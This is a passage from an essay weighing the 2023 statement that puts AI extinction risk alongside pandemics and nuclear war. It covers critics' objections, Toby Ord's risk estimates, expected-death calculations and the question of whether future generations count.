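Hendrycks compared the signers with nuclear scientists before the bomb. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who wants a historical record, since no atomic bomb had killed anyone when those physicists began to worry. But it is a poor reply to the objection about mechanism, because the physicists had one. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It required an element whose atoms release, on average, more than one neutron for each one they absorb, so a sceptic could have named the measurement that would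 settle whether to worry. In 1939, Szilard and other physicists found that uranium meets this requirement.

Hendrycks's other example, in the Center for AI Safety's press release, was that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". That was largely true, but epidemiologists had studied earlier pandemics for decades and broadly agreed that another would come. The example supports listening to specialists before a disaster, but it is less helpful when they disagree, as they do about AI.

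### Where was climate change?

Lazar and colleagues noted that the statement left out catastrophic climate change, which they wrote had "very likely already begun". On LessWrong, one reader of the launch post said they had already seen several people dismiss the whole statement because of this omission.

Climate change certainly belonged on the list if it was meant for dangers that are already here, but there is a case for leaving it out if the list was meant for dangers that could cause extinction. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill both concluded that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low, although other researchers call its worst cases "dangerously unexplored". But the extinction standard would also exclude nuclear war and natural pandemics. It is hard to think of a rule that would keep those two and drop climate change,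 except perhaps that a danger must be able to kill millions of people within a year.

Bill McKibben, who had been warning about global warming since the 1980s, signed the statement even though he had more reason than most to mind that it left out climate change. He told O'Brien that people had not heeded the early warnings about climate change, and that with AI "it would be smart to actually think this one through" before it was too late.

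The climate warnings of the 1980s also came with a mechanism. Scientists knew that carbon dioxide traps heat, Svante Arrhenius had calculated the effect in 1896, and instruments in Hawaii had recorded the rise of the gas since 1958. People who ignored those warnings ignored much better evidence than the 2023 sentence offered. But McKibben's point about timing doesn't depend on this. Once the world has built its economy around a technology, whether oil or AI, giving it up becomes very expensive, so it makes sense to ask about the dangers early.

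### A severe understatement

Some people made the opposite objection, that the comparison makes AI look too safe. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that they had signed the statement but considered it "a severe understatement". In *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the book's title, except that he would add "probably" before "dies". Someone with either view would consider a pandemic that kills one person in a hundred a much smaller problem than AI.

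A reader on LessWrong objected that nuclear war can't cause extinction and so shouldn't be listed with AI, which can. This reader thought engineered pandemics might one day cause extinction too, but considered them less urgent than AI. Another reader called this splitting hairs, since not everyone thinks extinction is fundamentally different from other catastrophes, and anyone who judges dangers by expected deaths might rank AI and nuclear war about equally.

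Ó hÉigeartaigh's review mostly supports the first reader on severity. He judged nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with other threats. Even if five billion people died, about three billion would be left. He also knew of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to kill everyone.

Engineered organisms are harder to rule out. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They feared the bacteria could get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Estimates of the extinction risk from engineered organisms in general range from "extremely low" to Ord's 1 in 30 for the coming century.

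Ord, who signed the 2023 statement, had published his estimates three years earlier in his book *The Precipice*. They are for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, a wider class than extinction:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |

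By Ord's estimates, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. "Pandemics" covers both natural and engineered ones, and his estimates for the two differ by a factor of more than 300. Ord meant the figures only to show the right order of magnitude, and Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that such figures contain some guesswork. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. Still, Ord's estimates show that one careful signer thought AI far more dangerous than the other items on the list, at least for humanity's survival.

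*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Hendrycks, the director of the organization that wrote the statement, as saying in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years before. He apparently considered disaster much more likely than not, but still published a statement that put AI next to pandemics.

The statement is consistent because it calls pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks" without claiming that they could cause extinction. It compares the worst possible outcome of AI with two dangers that would usually do much less harm. The comparison will therefore seem too weak to people who judge by the worst outcome and too strong to people who judge by what has already happened.

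Krueger, who had initiated the statement, went further in January 2026 and put AI above every other problem, where the statement had put it "alongside" other risks. A survey had asked him how people could become more resilient as AI changed their lives, and he complained that the questions assumed people would still exist. He wrote that reducing the risk of extinction "ought to be an overriding priority", because all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct, and he called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

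Krueger used the stronger word because he thought the disempowerment and extinction of humanity could be more likely than not. Without that estimate, his argument has the same flaw as Pour's, because it would make any chance of extinction, however small, override everything else. "Meaningless" is also too strong, because a hospital that saves a child this year has done some good even if humanity dies out in 2040.

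### "Alongside" and "on scale with"

The press release was headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The headline compares the size of the two dangers, but the scientists had agreed only to list them together.

It is unclear what kind of size the headline writer meant. If it was the number of deaths, the headline understates the danger, because extinction would kill more people than any nuclear war is likely to. If it was probability, the signers would have had to believe that extinction from AI was about as likely as nuclear war. If it was probability multiplied by deaths, they would have needed estimates of both. The sentence they signed contains none of these comparisons.

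The stronger version is still in use. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, says on its website that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", and quotes the 2023 sentence as support. "On par" would be too weak for Hendrycks or Yudkowsky, but it may be far too strong for someone who signed because even a small risk of extinction deserves attention.

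Yann LeCun compared only the probabilities. He calls every estimate of p(doom) a wild guess, but Axios quotes him as saying that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone could agree with him and still sign the 2023 statement, because a less likely disaster can belong on the same list as nuclear war if it would be much worse. They would have to reject the headline, though, if it was about probability.

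### How the missing number changes the ranking

One way to compare the dangers is to multiply the probability of each by the number of people it would kill. In this example the probabilities are invented, and all of them are for the same century:

| Danger | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Extinction from AI, higher guess | 1% | 8.2 billion | 82 million |
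| Extinction from AI, lower guess | 0.01% | 8.2 billion | 0.82 million |

With the higher guess, AI is nearly as serious as nuclear war, and "alongside" is a good description. With the lower guess, nuclear war is more than 120 times as serious. The two are equally serious if the chance of extinction from AI is about 1.2 percent (100 million / 8.2 billion).

The two groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament would rank AI and nuclear war differently by expected deaths. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI gives about 31 million expected deaths, fewer than from nuclear war, while the AI experts' 3 percent gives 246 million, which is more. Each group could accept the 2023 statement and reject the other's ranking. The ranking also depends on how deadly a nuclear war would be. If it killed five billion people, as in the worst forecast for a war between Russia and the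 United States, its expected deaths would rise to 500 million, and AI would rank second even on the experts' estimate.

Governments also need to know how much of each risk they can remove. Suppose $1 billion spent on arms control would cut the chance of nuclear war from 10 to 9.9 percent, preventing one million expected deaths. The same money spent on AI safety might cut the chance of extinction from 1 to 0.95 percent, preventing 4.1 million. AI safety would then be the better use of the money, even though AI was the smaller danger in the table. If nobody knew how to reduce the risk from AI, the money should go to arms control. Lazar and colleagues made a version of this argument when they said that people can reduce the harm from existing AI now, without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance.

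### Do future generations count?

Extinction also prevents everyone who would have lived later from being born. The ranking depends more on whether that counts as a loss than on anything in the table.

If the population stayed at 8.2 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 102.5 million would be born each year. Over another million years, roughly how long a mammal species typically survives, that would come to about 102.5 trillion people. A 0.01 percent chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of about 10 billion lives, a hundred times the figure for nuclear war. Even a one-in-a-million chance would mean an expected loss about as large as that from nuclear war.

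But a nuclear war might also destroy humanity's future. If the survivors of a war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out, a 10 percent chance of war would mean a 0.01 percent chance of extinction, the same as the lower guess for AI. Someone who counts future people therefore has to ask how well the survivors would recover.

Readers on LessWrong also disagreed about whether survivors could rebuild civilization. One thought they would have up to a billion years to do it, and that even a million would be more than enough, since it took only about 11,000 years to get from the first stone temples to the present. Another replied that people have already used up the easily reached coal and oil, so survivors might never get past a pre-industrial economy.

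The second reader also refused to count people who don't exist yet, and thought a trillion happy people were no better than a million. But this reader still considered extinction worse than the deaths it would cause, because people alive today want the world to go on after them and want what they did to matter to somebody. On that view, the loss is greater than 8.2 billion deaths, though nobody has a good way to say by how much, and it is far smaller than 102.5 trillion.

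Ó hÉigeartaigh describes two other criticisms. One is that concern for hypothetical future lives can distract from disasters already happening to people, particularly marginalised and Indigenous people. The other is that enormous stakes could seem to justify almost anything, including a pre-emptive war or an authoritarian government. The second criticism is a good reason not to let a government act on the arithmetic alone, though it doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong.

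Some economists would shrink the total by giving less weight to later lives. If each year counts for 1 percent less than the year before, the 102.5 trillion future people count as only about 10 billion. Many philosophers object that a person's life doesn't matter less because it begins later. With that discount, though, a 0.01 percent chance of extinction from AI means an expected loss equivalent to about 1.8 million lives, again far below that of the nuclear war in the example.
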